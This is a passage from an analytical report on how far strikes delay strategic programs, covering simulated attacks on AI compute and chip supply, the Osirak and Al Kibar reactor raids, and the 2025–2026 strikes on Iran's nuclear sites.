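But the supply-chain attack has to come early, because closing the factories makes little difference once the project has installed most of the chips it needs. Adding strikes on data centers doesn't raise the peak delay much, but it keeps the attack effective until later in the project. The endless campaign would delay the project most, if an attacker could sustain it.

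Overall, the author suggests thinking of strikes on compute as causing a delay of one to five years. No scenario with an attack in the last year before superintelligence produced a delay of more than three years.

A rough calculation shows why timing matters. Suppose algorithms keep improving 3.5-fold a year whatever happens to the chips, and that after any halt in deliveries, suppliers resume the old plan where it stopped. One project is close to its goal and needs 4 times its present effective compute, which would normally take about 8 months. Another needs 100 times its present effective compute, which would normally take about 25 months.

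| Damage | Delay if the project needs 4 times its effective compute | Delay if it needs 100 times |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of chips lost, deliveries continue | 3 months | 3 weeks |
| No chips lost, no deliveries for three years | 6 months | 15 months |
| 90% of chips lost, no deliveries for three years | 28 months | 19 months |

The project that is close to its goal can get there without new chips, because better algorithms will let it finish on the chips it has. It faces a long delay only if it loses both its existing chips and the supply of new ones. The distant project will need far more chips than it has today, so losing its current chips as well adds only 4 months to the delay from the closed factories. The simulation shows the same pattern with a far more detailed model. The figures in the table, especially in the bottom row, would be higher if they included the effect of fewer chips slowing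 research.

### How much pooling recovers

The simulation also tests a case in which the government gives the leading company 90% of the country's surviving compute and 90% of everything built later. The company puts all of it into research and stops serving customers, who would otherwise have taken 37% of its compute at first and about 9% later. This nearly eliminates the delay from the medium attack. After an attack on the supply chain alone, the company can end up ahead of where it would have been without the attack, because it gets more chips from other companies than it loses in new deliveries.

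American figures for the end of 2025 illustrate this result. The country had roughly 12 million H100-equivalents. OpenAI was using about 1.7 million, half of them (about 870,000) for research. An attack that destroyed 90% of all American compute would have left 1.2 million. Nine-tenths of that is 1.08 million, about a quarter more than OpenAI had for research before the attack.

In practice, some of that advantage would disappear because the pooled chips would be of several kinds and scattered over many sites. The advantage also depends on whether the government would have pooled its chips without an attack. A government worried enough to pool them after a strike might have done so anyway as the race grew more intense. A project that already had the whole country's chips would have lost 90% of its compute in the strike and couldn't recover any of it by pooling.

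### Whether the money keeps coming

The simulation assumes that the defending state keeps racing despite the attack and spends whatever is needed to stay on its original construction schedule. Its author concedes that strikes would probably frighten private investors and their insurers, and that the government might or might not replace the lost investment.

This assumption may matter more than the number of chips destroyed. Suppose an attack did no damage but scared investors so badly that the project's compute doubled every 18 months instead of every nine. The project would reach eight times its present compute after 54 months instead of 27, a delay of more than two years. If it instead lost 90% of its chips but kept its investors, the delay would be about six weeks.

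Whitfill and his co-authors show how slow growth in computing power can delay AI progress even without an attack. They study the time horizon, a measure devised by the research group METR, which is the length of the software tasks an AI can complete with a given reliability, based on how long the tasks take humans. For 50% reliability, it doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. In their model, the time horizon depends on effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for the efficiency of algorithms, and algorithms improve with the compute spent on experiments. Because compute and the time horizon both grew at steady rates over those years, they derive that the two growth rates are proportional. If compute grows half as fast, so does the time horizon.

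Whitfill and colleagues tested part of this model on two families of open language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but share the same training methods. Under the model, the time horizon must rise with training compute along a straight line on logarithmic scales, with the same slope for every family. One shared slope explained about 91% of the variation within the families, or 95% after adjusting for how efficiently each language model used its training data. The line flattened a little at the top, and the researchers don't consider the evidence decisive.

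Under OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028, the model predicts that AI able to do month-long tasks with 50% reliability will arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, it arrives seven years later than the trend suggests. These dates depend on spending plans from 2025 and may already be wrong, but the gaps suggest that an ordinary slowdown in spending can delay progress as much as the most destructive attacks in the simulation.

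### Whether software progress speeds up

The simulation's upper limits also depend on AI speeding up its own development. Once AI systems do the research, each improvement speeds up the next, and the project eventually reaches its target even with few chips. The author says the conclusion that strikes delay superintelligence but can't prevent it holds only if this happens.

Whitfill and his co-authors assume the opposite. In their equation, the only input to better algorithms is compute for experiments, so extra researchers, human or AI, make no difference. If they are right, algorithmic progress would fade soon after the supply of new chips stopped. A three-year halt in deliveries would delay a project by up to three years, compared with the 6 or 15 months in the table above, and a longer halt would delay it correspondingly more. The two approaches differ much less about a strike on data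 centers alone, because in both the project recovers as long as new chips keep coming.

The equation leaves out AI labor, which was easier to defend in 2025 than it is now, when Anthropic estimates that its own model leads about a quarter of the company's research and development. But a million AI researchers would still need chips to test their ideas, and how far they could get by thinking alone is an open question. In an appendix, Whitfill and his co-authors add labor to the equation and find that their main result holds if labor slows down along with compute. That could well happen after a strike, since AI researchers, like experiments, run on chips.

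Some criticism of the AI Futures model also applies to the simulation. The model's date for superintelligence is very sensitive to how quickly AI systems acquire "research taste", the ability to choose worthwhile experiments, as their effective compute grows. One published commentary lists having ten times less compute for experiments among the factors that could stretch the period between fully automated coding and superintelligence to more than six and a half years. It also notes that the model's 90% range for how fast research would go with unlimited coding labor runs from 2 to 201. Because that input is uncertain by a factor of a hundred, the three-year limit for late attacks is better read as a result of one set of assumptions than as a forecast.

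The simulation also covers only compute. Killing researchers or corrupting a training run would add to the delay, and so would a wider war that cut off electricity or trade. Open-weight or stolen models, which the simulation also leaves out, could shorten the delay by letting a bombed project skip some of the work.

### Delaney's 25%

Delaney estimates a 25% chance that sabotage will slow American AI by six months or more, based mostly on guesses about politics. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it will sabotage American AI. If both happen, he gives a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war.

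Most of this work ends with the attack and the amount of compute destroyed. The simulation takes both as given and estimates how late the project will be. Delaney's figure also covers every kind of sabotage from cyberattacks to nuclear explosions, so it doesn't show what a conventional strike on data centers would achieve.

His definitions make the 25% figure even harder to interpret. He counts the second step as satisfied only if the attacks themselves delay American AI by at least six months, so by his numbers the chance of such a delay is 70% × 60%, or 42%. The 25% is the chance that the attacks cause this delay and the United States also backs down.

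Delaney gives no separate number for rebuilding itself. He counters the idea that the United States could move its training underground or scatter it, arguing that this would take time and money, which could let China catch up.

The formulas also give the losses needed to meet his six-month threshold, again assuming a nine-month doubling time. If growth has to restart from the surviving chips, destroying 37% of them puts the project permanently six months behind. If deliveries continue on schedule, the attacker has to destroy 59% to keep the project below its old level of compute for six months. Even destroying every chip would then delay the project by only about five months in reaching twice its old compute. To make that delay six months or more, the attacker would also have to hold up the replacements.

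## Why did Iraq's nuclear program continue after Osirak when Syria's did not after Al Kibar?

States have bombed nuclear programs to stop their research, though nobody has yet bombed an AI project's data centers for that purpose. Israeli aircraft destroyed the unfinished Osirak reactor near Baghdad in June 1981 and another unfinished reactor at Al Kibar in eastern Syria in September 2007. Each country lost the most important building in its nuclear program. Iraq responded with a secret program many times larger than the first, and was a few years from a bomb when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. As far as anyone knows, Syria has not tried to restart its program.

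A nuclear bomb needs either plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Plutonium forms when uranium absorbs neutrons inside a running reactor, and chemists then have to separate it, a step called reprocessing. Enrichment, which raises the share of the isotope uranium-235 from the natural 0.7% to about 90%, needs no reactor. Both Iraq and Syria had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, promising not to build nuclear weapons and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspection agency, inspect their nuclear sites.

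### What Osirak could have produced

Iraq asked France for a gas-graphite reactor that could have made enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year. In 1975 France agreed to supply Osirak instead, a 70-megawatt research reactor that used ordinary water and was much worse at making plutonium, according to *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (Reiter, 2005). Saddam Hussein, then Iraq's vice president, still publicly called the purchase the first real step toward an Arab atomic weapon.

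The most direct way for Iraq to misuse Osirak was to divert its fuel to a bomb. In 1980 France delivered about 12 kilograms of uranium enriched to 93%, which is weapons-grade. But that was only about half of the 25 kilograms the IAEA counts as enough for one bomb, and IAEA inspectors kept track of the fuel.

Iraq could also have made plutonium by placing extra uranium in and around the reactor's core. To get enough for one bomb, its staff would have had to move highly radioactive rods in or out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times, rearrange the core and falsify the operating records. French technicians worked at the site every day, and IAEA inspectors were due as often as every two weeks.

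Experts disagreed widely about how much plutonium Osirak could have made if nobody had interfered. The highest figure in Reiter's article comes from Jeremy Tamsett, whose 2004 paper Reiter considers the best-argued defense of the raid. The last column of the table shows how long it would take at each rate to produce 5 kilograms, enough for one bomb of the most sophisticated design.

| Who made the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kilograms |
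|---|---|---|
| Tamsett | 25 kg | Under 3 months |
| Israel | 8 kg | 7 to 8 months |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Iraq | 2 kg | 2½ years |
| CIA | 1 kg | 5 years |

Iraq might not have managed such an efficient design, and would then have needed more plutonium and time. The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, thought Iraq would most likely need 10 to 30 years to make enough plutonium for one warhead.

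On June 7, 1981, eight Israeli F-16s dropped 16 bombs and destroyed the main reactor before it had run. The attack took less than two minutes and killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Israeli agents had already damaged the reactor's core in a French warehouse in April 1979, and Iranian jets had done minor damage to the site in September 1980. After the 1981 raid, Iraq still had its scientists, its French fuel and a small training reactor that was almost useless for making plutonium.

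### The secret program after the raid

Within months of the Osirak strike, Saddam decided to build a bomb in secret. In September 1981 he brought back Jafar Dhia Jafar, a leading nuclear physicist whom he had imprisoned, and told him that Iraq needed something to deter Israel. By Reiter's figures, which come from former members of the program, it grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. A fellow scientist and two former weapons inspectors have accused one of those members, Khidhir Hamza, of exaggerating or of overstating his role, but even half the reported growth would have been very large.

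Iraq never replaced the reactor. Saudi Arabia agreed to help pay for a new one, but France eventually declined to build it. In 1985 Iraq began planning a plutonium reactor of its own, which was to use pumps, generators and heat exchangers salvaged from Osirak. The plans never got beyond theoretical studies, and Iraq had more or less abandoned them by 1988. If Iraq could only have built a bomb by replacing the reactor, the raid might have ended the program.

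Uranium enrichment gave Iraq another way to make material for a bomb. Iraq could do the work in ordinary-looking factories and buy the equipment piece by piece. It obtained centrifuge technology from West Germany and uranium ore from Brazil, Portugal and Niger. Yugoslav contractors built a plant for a second enrichment method, which separates isotopes with magnets. The Soviet KGB taught the Iraqis to disguise and scatter their factories, and to build walls that would blow away in an explosion but leave the structure standing, so that workers could repair the building quickly.

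Iraq also stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so IAEA inspectors could confirm that Osirak was in ruins, while the new sites stayed hidden. According to one account, Jafar had told Saddam, "Better we stay inside and learn how to deceive them."

The work went slowly until about 1987. When Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, its engineers had only one working centrifuge, but they were equipped to make more and planned to build 1,000. Jafar expected to have enough enriched uranium for one bomb by 1993 or 1994. The former weapons inspector David Albright later estimated that Iraq would have had enough for two bombs by 1995 and for three more each year from 1997.

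*Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) draws on new Iraqi sources, including interviews with Jafar and other scientists. It concludes that the raid led Iraq to start a covert weapons program, but also forced that program onto a slower and more difficult technical route. Before the raid, Iraq's pursuit of a bomb had been "directionless and disorganized", in a passage that Bennett Ramberg quotes in the Arms Control Association's *Osirak and Its Lessons for Iran Policy*. It lacked steady political direction and had no large facility that inspectors didn't visit. After the raid it had both the direction and the facilities, and despite enormous waste it brought Iraq to the threshold of a weapon within a decade.

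*Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a policy brief she published with the Belfer Center later that year, says Iraq did not intend to make bomb material at Osirak. Iraq wanted its scientists to learn skills they would need if it later acquired a reactor that was better at making plutonium and not subject to inspections. On this account, Israel was delaying that training rather than the production of bomb material.

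### Did the raid gain time?

Reiter gives three reasons to doubt that the Osirak raid achieved much. The reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium. If Iraq had tried to make it there anyway, the French or the inspectors would probably have noticed, and France would have stopped supplying fuel. The raid also seems to have made Saddam want a bomb more.

Defenders of the raid think it delayed Iraq's nuclear program by many years. Fields reports in *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981* that Israel claimed at the time to have set Iraq back by at least a decade, and that President Bill Clinton later called the attack "a really good thing". In 2002 the former Israeli prime minister Ehud Barak put the delay at as much as 15 years. Tamsett argues that losing Osirak forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to enrichment, which it failed to master before the 1991 Gulf War.

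Much of this disagreement comes from different estimates of when Osirak would have produced enough plutonium for a bomb if it had started up in 1982 and run without interference. After the raid, Jafar expected to have enough enriched uranium for a bomb in 1993 or 1994. By Israel's figure, Iraq would have had 5 kilograms of plutonium by late 1982 or early 1983, so the raid delayed the bomb by more than ten years. By the CIA's figure, the plutonium would have been ready in 1987, so the delay was six or seven years. By the Congressional Research Service's estimate, it would not have been ready before 1992, so the raid delayed the bomb by two years at most and may have brought it closer.

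All of these results assume that Iraq could have cheated for as long as it needed to, and that it would have had a working bomb design by the time the plutonium was ready. Iraqi scientists still had not solved several basic design problems in 1991, and Reiter points out that they would have faced most of those problems with either material. Even with the plutonium, Iraq would probably not have had a weapon by the Gulf War. Defenders could reply that a government that already had the material would have worked harder on the design.

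The two sides also disagree about what would have happened if Israel had not bombed Osirak. Tamsett assumes Iraq would have found a way around the inspectors, or spent its money on secret plutonium reactors instead of enrichment. Reiter assumes France would have kept its word and cut off the fuel. Braut-Hegghammer's finding implies the program might have stayed disorganized for some years.

The critics' argument is also open to doubt. The agreement that put French technicians at Osirak ran only until 1989. IAEA inspectors visited Iraq throughout the 1980s and missed the secret program, although cheating is much harder at a reactor full of foreign staff than at a factory nobody knows about. Saddam was also interested in a bomb before the raid. Ramberg notes that Saddam repeatedly told aides between 1978 and 1981 that Iraq needed nuclear weapons to confront Israel.

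The evidence that the raid strengthened Saddam's will is good but not conclusive. He brought Jafar back three months after the raid and mentioned Israel as the reason. But Iraq had been at war with Iran since September 1980, which was reason enough to want a more powerful weapon. And the best witnesses are scientists from the program, who may prefer to say that they began working on a bomb only after Israel attacked.

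The raid probably delayed Iraq's earliest possible date for a bomb if Iraq would have cheated quickly and successfully. But if Osirak would have run under supervision for years, the raid replaced a weak program that outsiders could watch with a strong one that they couldn't. Lewis (2005) writes in *Osirak Revisited* that he would rather have faced the reactor under inspection than the program that followed.

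Iraq's nuclear program ended because Iraq chose to invade Kuwait in August 1990. After the invasion, Iraqi scientists rushed to turn their reactor fuel into a bomb, but failed. The United States and its allies bombed Iraq heavily in early 1991. According to Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, many bombs aimed at nuclear sites missed, and other sites were not attacked because the Americans did not know about them. UN inspectors then found and dismantled what was left. Fields thinks it very possible that Iraq would otherwise have been able to build a weapon by the mid-to-late 1990s.

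### What Israel destroyed at Al Kibar

Syria built its reactor in secret, with help from North Korea, at a site near Deir ez-Zor. The reactor was much better suited to weapons than Osirak. Al-Monitor's *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete* (2026) reports that Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, described it as nearly complete and of a type very efficient at producing material for nuclear weapons. Israel bombed it on September 6, 2007, before it started running.

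Iraq could protest by showing the world its bombed reactor, but Syria bulldozed the ruins of its own, apparently to keep the IAEA from learning more. President Bashar al-Assad's government insisted that the site had been a conventional military base. IAEA inspectors visited in June 2008 and found particles of processed uranium, but Syria then refused them further access. In May 2011 the agency concluded that the building had very likely been a reactor that Syria should have declared. Its board reported Syria to the UN Security Council the next month, but the council took no action.

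The case stayed open until rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. Inspectors took samples that year at three places linked to the reactor and found many particles of processed natural uranium at one of them, according to the Arms Control Association (2025). Some were consistent with turning uranium ore concentrate into uranium oxide, an early step in making fuel. The new president, Ahmed al-Sharaa, gave the IAEA unrestricted access in June 2025.

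In July 2026 the new government told the IAEA about another site. Grossi and his inspectors found 73 metric tons of natural uranium metal there in August, including 55 tons in finished fuel rods, according to Ynetnews' *73 tons of uranium revealed at secret nuclear site in Syria* (2026). The rest was scrap and waste. In September the IAEA reported that Assad's government had hidden a reactor under construction, a fuel fabrication plant and a fuel storage site. Assad's government had also stored building materials at another location, where it planned to do reprocessing, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The agency then closed its investigation.

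These finds make it more striking that Syria did not rebuild, because it had lost one building but still had the fuel. The 55 tons would roughly fill North Korea's similar reactor at Yongbyon, and apparently sat in storage for almost 19 years. According to Ynetnews, Israeli officials said their air force bombed the entrances of a secret storage site, probably the one holding this fuel, shortly after Assad fell.

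The inspectors have reported nothing that points to a second reactor or an enrichment program. This is stronger evidence than outsiders had before 2024, because the new government had little reason to protect Assad's secrets. It isn't proof, because the new government may not know everything the old one did. Asharq Al-Awsat's *IAEA Finds Uranium Traces in Syria Linked to Site Bombed by Israel* reported that in 2025 the new authorities had no explanation for the uranium particles either.

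### Why Syria did not rebuild

Syria's civil war came too late to be the main reason its nuclear program didn't continue. The war began in March 2011, three and a half years after the raid on Al Kibar. Saddam had put Jafar back to work three months after the Osirak raid. The war does help explain why Syria didn't resume the program later, when the government was fighting for survival and the Islamic State group held the land around Al Kibar.

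Syria's dependence on North Korea probably mattered more. Ramberg calls Al Kibar "North Korean-engineered" and argues that bombing can halt a program if the country lacks the scientific capacity to rebuild. Iraq had also bought its reactor from abroad and couldn't replace it without France, but it had enough physicists and engineers to start again with a different technology. There is no sign that Syria had a comparable group. Syrians could apparently make fuel, perhaps with foreign help, but that is a much smaller task than designing a reactor or an enrichment plant.

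North Korea could in principle have built a second reactor for Syria. It still had the design and the engineers, and it needed money. But in October 2007, a month after the raid, it promised in disarmament talks not to pass nuclear technology to others. After the United States published its evidence about Al Kibar in April 2008, North Korea and Syria also had to expect foreign intelligence services to look closely at any large shipment or unexplained building in the Syrian desert.

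Exposure hurt Syria more than Iraq. Osirak was a declared civilian reactor, so the raid revealed nothing new about it. Reiter writes that Iraq used the attack to pretend that its nuclear work was over, which made other countries less suspicious. Al Kibar had been a secret, and the raid brought inspectors who asked questions about it for nearly two decades. But this attention can't fully explain why Syria's program didn't continue, because Syria kept the inspectors away from most of what they wanted to see.

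Money was another obstacle for Syria. Iraq had large oil revenues, and foreign loans while it fought Iran. If Iraq really spent $10 billion on its nuclear program, that was about a quarter of Syria's economic output in 2007. But a single reactor would have cost far less, and Syria had found the money for one before.

Assad may also have decided that another attempt was not worth the risk. Since 1981 Israel has followed the Begin Doctrine, named after the prime minister who ordered the Osirak raid. *The Begin Doctrine* (Yadlin, 2018) defines it as a rule that no state that is hostile to Israel and calls for its destruction may develop nuclear weapons that could threaten it. Syria could therefore expect another raid on any reactor that Israel found. Saddam faced the same threat, but he could hide his workshops. A reactor is harder to hide because it needs a large building and a great deal of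 cooling.

Israel's silence may have made it easier for Assad to give up his nuclear program. Begin announced the Osirak raid and defended it in public, but Israel did not officially admit bombing Al Kibar until March 2018. Since Assad denied there had been a reactor, he had no public defeat to avenge. This is a guess about Assad's motives. Iraqi records and memoirs help explain Saddam's decision, but no Syrian records have come out to support this account of Assad's.

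### Other attacks on nuclear programs

Two raids are a small sample, but Kreps and Fuhrmann (2011), in *Attacking the Atom*, examined whether 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007 had each delayed the target's ability to build a bomb. They found that peacetime attacks caused modest delays. Wartime attacks caused less delay, often because the bombs missed or the attacker did not know where the important sites were.

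The wartime cases, which Fuhrmann describes in his survey, are quite varied:

- **Norway, 1942–1944.** Germany's nuclear program depended on heavy water from one plant in occupied Norway. A British commando raid failed in 1942. In November 1943 Allied aircraft dropped hundreds of bombs on the plant and set back production by a few months. The attacks continued, and when Germany tried to ship the heavy water and equipment out in 1944, saboteurs sank the ferry.
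- **Iraq and Iran, 1980–1988.** Iranian jets slightly damaged Osirak in September 1980. Iraq bombed Iran's unfinished power reactor at Bushehr several times from 1984.
- **Iraq, 1991–1998.** After the Gulf War, the United States hit an enrichment plant with cruise missiles in January 1993, and in December 1998 it and Britain bombed a plant that housed machine tools useful for making centrifuges.

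Bushehr, like Al Kibar, depended on foreign builders. West German companies had been building it, and they did not return to finish it after the Iraqi raids. Iran had to wait for Russian engineers, who took over in the 1990s, and the plant did not supply electricity until 2011. The bombing accounts for only part of the delay. Other causes included the Iranian revolution, American pressure on suppliers and slow construction.

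The Norwegian case differs from both Israeli raids because the Allies kept attacking. Germany lost only months of production to the 1943 bombing. It lost the heavy water permanently because it gave up on protecting the plant and moved the material, and saboteurs attacked the shipment on the way.

In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2012), Fuhrmann and Kreps explain why the two peacetime raids did relatively well. Iraq and Syria had each concentrated their facilities in one place, so Israel had to destroy only one target. The raids could also "stigmatize" a program, making foreign suppliers less willing to help it, as happened with France after 1981. Neither Iraq nor Syria had people who could quickly rebuild what was lost. Fuhrmann and Kreps thought Iran would recover faster because it had scattered sites and its own experts.

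Their peacetime result rests on only two raids, Osirak and Al Kibar, and if Reiter is right about Iraq, Osirak was hardly a success. The stigma was also limited. France refused to build Iraq another reactor, but West German companies sold it centrifuge technology.

Kreps and Fuhrmann also found that attacks delayed a program only when they came well before the country was close to a bomb. That makes sense if young programs depend on one building and a few suppliers. But the delay from an early attack is harder to measure, because nobody can know how fast a country many years from a bomb would have built one otherwise.

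### What separates the two outcomes

In her policy brief, Braut-Hegghammer suggests that the effect of an attack depends on how advanced the program is. A state that has just begun may find rebuilding too expensive, and may not find anyone willing to sell it sensitive technology. A state partway to mastering the whole process may or may not rebuild. A state that has already mastered it can rebuild quickly. It has also invested more in the program, and a larger number of powerful people have careers that depend on it, so an attack may speed the program up.

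Iraq and Syria fit this scale better if judged by what each country could do without foreign help. They fit badly if judged by their reactors, because Iraq came back stronger despite a poor reactor and a disorganized program, while Syria stopped even though it had an almost finished reactor of a very suitable type, with fuel ready.

| | Iraq after 1981 | Syria after 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier of the reactor | France, which declined to replace it | North Korea, which is not known to have returned |
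| Scientists | 400 at first, later 7,000 | Probably few |
| Money | Large oil income and foreign loans | A much smaller economy |
| Another way to make bomb material | Enrichment, in hidden factories | None found |
| Attention from inspectors | They checked the ruins and missed the new sites | They pursued the case until 2026 |
| The leader's response | Enlarged the program within months | Cleared the site and denied everything |

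The clearest difference is that Iraq, unlike Syria, had enough trained people to take another route after losing its foreign supplier. Saddam was also determined and had the money to expand the program from 400 scientists to thousands. Iraq needed both the scientists and the determination. It tried to design its own reactor and failed despite that determination, and the same scientists had achieved little before 1981 because they had no clear orders.

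Iraq's recovery also depended on secrecy. It took about ten years, and nobody bombed the new sites in that time because nobody outside Iraq knew where most of them were. Syria would have needed to hide a second reactor from countries that had already found the first. Two cases are too few to tell whether Syria would have restarted its program if it had had Iraq's scientists, or whether fear of another raid would have stopped it anyway.

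## How far have the strikes of 2025 and 2026 set back Iran's nuclear program?

Fuhrmann and Kreps predicted that Iran would recover from an attack faster than Iraq or Syria had. Israel and the United States have since bombed Iran's nuclear sites, in June 2025, and gone to war with Iran again, on February 28, 2026. American intelligence estimated that the first attacks added about half a year to the time Iran would need to build one bomb, and that the first two months of the new war added nothing. But Iran lost its ability to enrich uranium on a large scale. In early December 2026, more than 17 months after the first attacks, there was no public evidence that it had started again.

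Both results can be true, because making one bomb from uranium Iran already has is a far smaller job than running an enrichment industry. People often confuse the two tasks in public arguments about the strikes.

### From uranium to a weapon

Iran processes uranium ore into a powder called yellowcake, and then into uranium hexafluoride, which becomes a gas when heated. Centrifuges spin the gas at high speed to separate the lighter isotope, uranium-235, from the heavier one. Fuel for Iran's power reactor at Bushehr is 4.5% uranium-235, and a weapon needs about 90%. After reaching that level, Iran would have to build the bomb and probably make it small enough for a missile. PBS's *What to know about Iran's Pickaxe Mountain* says it would take "months or years" to get from 60% uranium to a usable weapon.

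Most of the enrichment work comes at the beginning. Natural uranium contains so little uranium-235 that a plant needs more than 140 kilograms of natural uranium to make one kilogram enriched to 60%. The plant then needs less than 2 kilograms of the 60% uranium to make one kilogram at 90%. By the standard measure of effort, uranium at 60% has already had about 99% of the enrichment it needs for a bomb.

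The IAEA calculates that about 42 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% is enough for one bomb if Iran enriches it further. In June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms, enough for ten.

### What the attacks hit

Israel attacked Iran from June 13 to June 24, 2025, and the United States joined on June 22 with strikes on Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) lists eight declared facilities that the attacks affected: two enrichment plants at Natanz, one at Fordow, four plants at Isfahan that convert uranium or make fuel, and an unfinished reactor at Khondab. Thirteen other declared facilities were undamaged.

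Fordow was the hardest target because Iran had built it inside a mountain, reportedly at least 80 meters down. The heaviest American bunker buster can reportedly penetrate about 60 meters. According to CSIS's *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* (2026), bombers dropped 12 of these bombs above a ventilation shaft, which let the blast reach the centrifuge hall. At Isfahan, where Iran kept enriched uranium in tunnels, the Americans fired cruise missiles at the entrances. This probably blocked access to the uranium but left it intact.

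In the 2026 war, the United States concentrated on Iran's leaders, conventional forces and arms industry, while Israel hit several nuclear sites. (Iranian drones damaged Amazon's data centers in the Gulf during the same war.) By March 3, satellite images showed damage to the entrance buildings of the main plant at Natanz. Later that month, an attack severely damaged the heavy water plant at Khondab. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring and NPT Safeguards Reports* (2026) also lists the yellowcake plant at Ardakan and a centrifuge workshop at Karaj that had already been hit in 2025. Iran also reported attacks on the Bushehr power plant site, where images showed a damaged structure about 350 meters from the reactor.

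The two sides agreed to a truce on April 7. On June 17 they signed a memorandum in which Iran promised to keep its nuclear program as it was. Trump declared the memorandum over in early July, and the Americans stepped up their strikes later that month. By late November there had been months of relative quiet but no peace agreement.

### The competing estimates

The first estimate, which leaked almost immediately, came from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service. On June 23, 2025, it judged that the American strikes of the day before had set Iran's nuclear program back by only a few months. *Defense Department intelligence report* (Price, Jalonick and colleagues, 2025) cited two people familiar with the classified assessment, who said that Fordow's entrance had collapsed but its underground structure had not, that most of Iran's centrifuges were intact,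 and that Iran had moved at least some of its highly enriched uranium before the strikes.

The White House called the assessment "flat-out wrong". Trump said the sites were "totally destroyed" and that Iran would never rebuild them, and Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said the program was in ruins. CIA Director John Ratcliffe said Iran would need years to rebuild several key facilities, and a Pentagon spokesman put the setback at one to two years. According to Dawn, Joshua Zarka, Israel's ambassador to France, said that killing Iran's nuclear scientists had set the program back "by quite a number of years".

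The best public account of the American estimates is a May 2026 Reuters report by Slattery, Landay and Banco. According to their sources, American agencies thought before June 2025 that Iran could produce enough bomb-grade uranium and build a weapon in about three to six months. After the June strikes, the agencies raised the estimate to between nine months and a year. They had not changed it again two months into the new war.

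In July 2026 The Jerusalem Post reported on American assessments that the 2025 strikes might have set Iran's nuclear program back by only six months if Iran had immediately begun repairs and restarted enrichment.

| Date | Whose estimate | Estimate | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 23, 2025 | Defense Intelligence Agency | A setback of a few months | Price and colleagues |
| June 23, 2025 | Ambassador Zarka | A setback of "quite a number of years" | Dawn |
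| June 24, 2025 | President Trump | Sites "totally destroyed"; Iran will never rebuild | Price and colleagues |
| June 25, 2025 | CIA director Ratcliffe | Years to rebuild several key facilities | CIA statement |
| July 2025 | Pentagon spokesman | A setback of one to two years | Press briefing |
| Summer 2025 | US intelligence agencies | 9 to 12 months to build a bomb, up from 3 to 6 | Slattery and colleagues |
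| May 2026 | US intelligence agencies | Unchanged | Slattery and colleagues |
| July 2026 | US assessments | A setback of six months, had Iran begun repairs at once | The Jerusalem Post |

Some of these figures are closer than they look. If the time to a bomb rose from between three and six months to between nine and twelve, the strikes added three to nine months, which is close to the DIA's "few months". Ratcliffe was talking about the time to rebuild facilities rather than the time to a bomb, so he may well have been right too.

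The DIA does seem to have been wrong about the centrifuges. By September 2025 the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington think tank, had concluded from IAEA reports that the attacks destroyed or disabled all of the nearly 22,000 centrifuges installed at Iran's three enrichment sites (Iran International, *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says*, 2025). The DIA had written its report within about a day of the strikes, before anyone outside Iran could know much about the underground halls.

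The estimates of how long Iran would need to build a bomb don't predict when it will have one, because they are measured from the day its leaders decide to build it. Before the June strikes, American agencies thought Iran's leaders had not made that decision. If they had made it just before the attack, the American figures imply that Iran could have had a bomb between September and December 2025 without the strikes, and between March and June 2026 with them. Those dates have passed without any public sign of a bomb, so either Iran hasn't tried to build one or the work is proving harder than the agencies expected. How much later Iran will have a bomb because of the strikes is therefore still unknown and may never be measurable.

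### Why the second war didn't change the estimate

Part of the reason is that the Americans were mostly aiming at other things. Some analysts told Slattery and colleagues that there were also few major nuclear targets left that were easy and safe to destroy. Eric Brewer, who used to lead American intelligence assessments of the program, said that as far as anyone knew, Iran still had all of its nuclear material, probably too deep for American bombs to reach.

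The time Iran needs to build one bomb therefore depends mainly on its uranium stockpile, and further damage to the ruined enrichment plants hardly changes it. American officials considered sending troops into the Isfahan tunnels to take the uranium. That would have lengthened the time considerably, but it would have been very dangerous.

Iran's position could be worse than the estimate suggests. Secretary of State Marco Rubio argued that Iran would find it harder to protect its nuclear sites if it rushed to build a weapon, because it has lost much of its air defense. That gives Iran a reason not to start, but it wouldn't necessarily slow undetected work. The reporters' sources also described a broad consensus among the American agencies, with occasional outliers.

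### The uranium that survived

The 440.9 kilograms of 60% uranium is an estimate for June 13, 2025, the day the bombing began. The IAEA had verified 432.9 kilograms and calculated the rest from the plants' operating records. Iran also had 184 kilograms of uranium enriched to 20% and about six metric tons enriched to between 2% and 5%. Starting from this material would shorten the work of making more 60% uranium.

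Nobody outside Iran has checked any of this since. The Institute for Science and International Security thinks 265 to 287 kilograms of the 60% uranium are buried at Isfahan and up to 80 kilograms at Fordow, with the rest at Natanz, according to Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026). If so, Isfahan alone holds enough for six bombs. The IAEA puts Isfahan's share somewhat lower, at about half the total.

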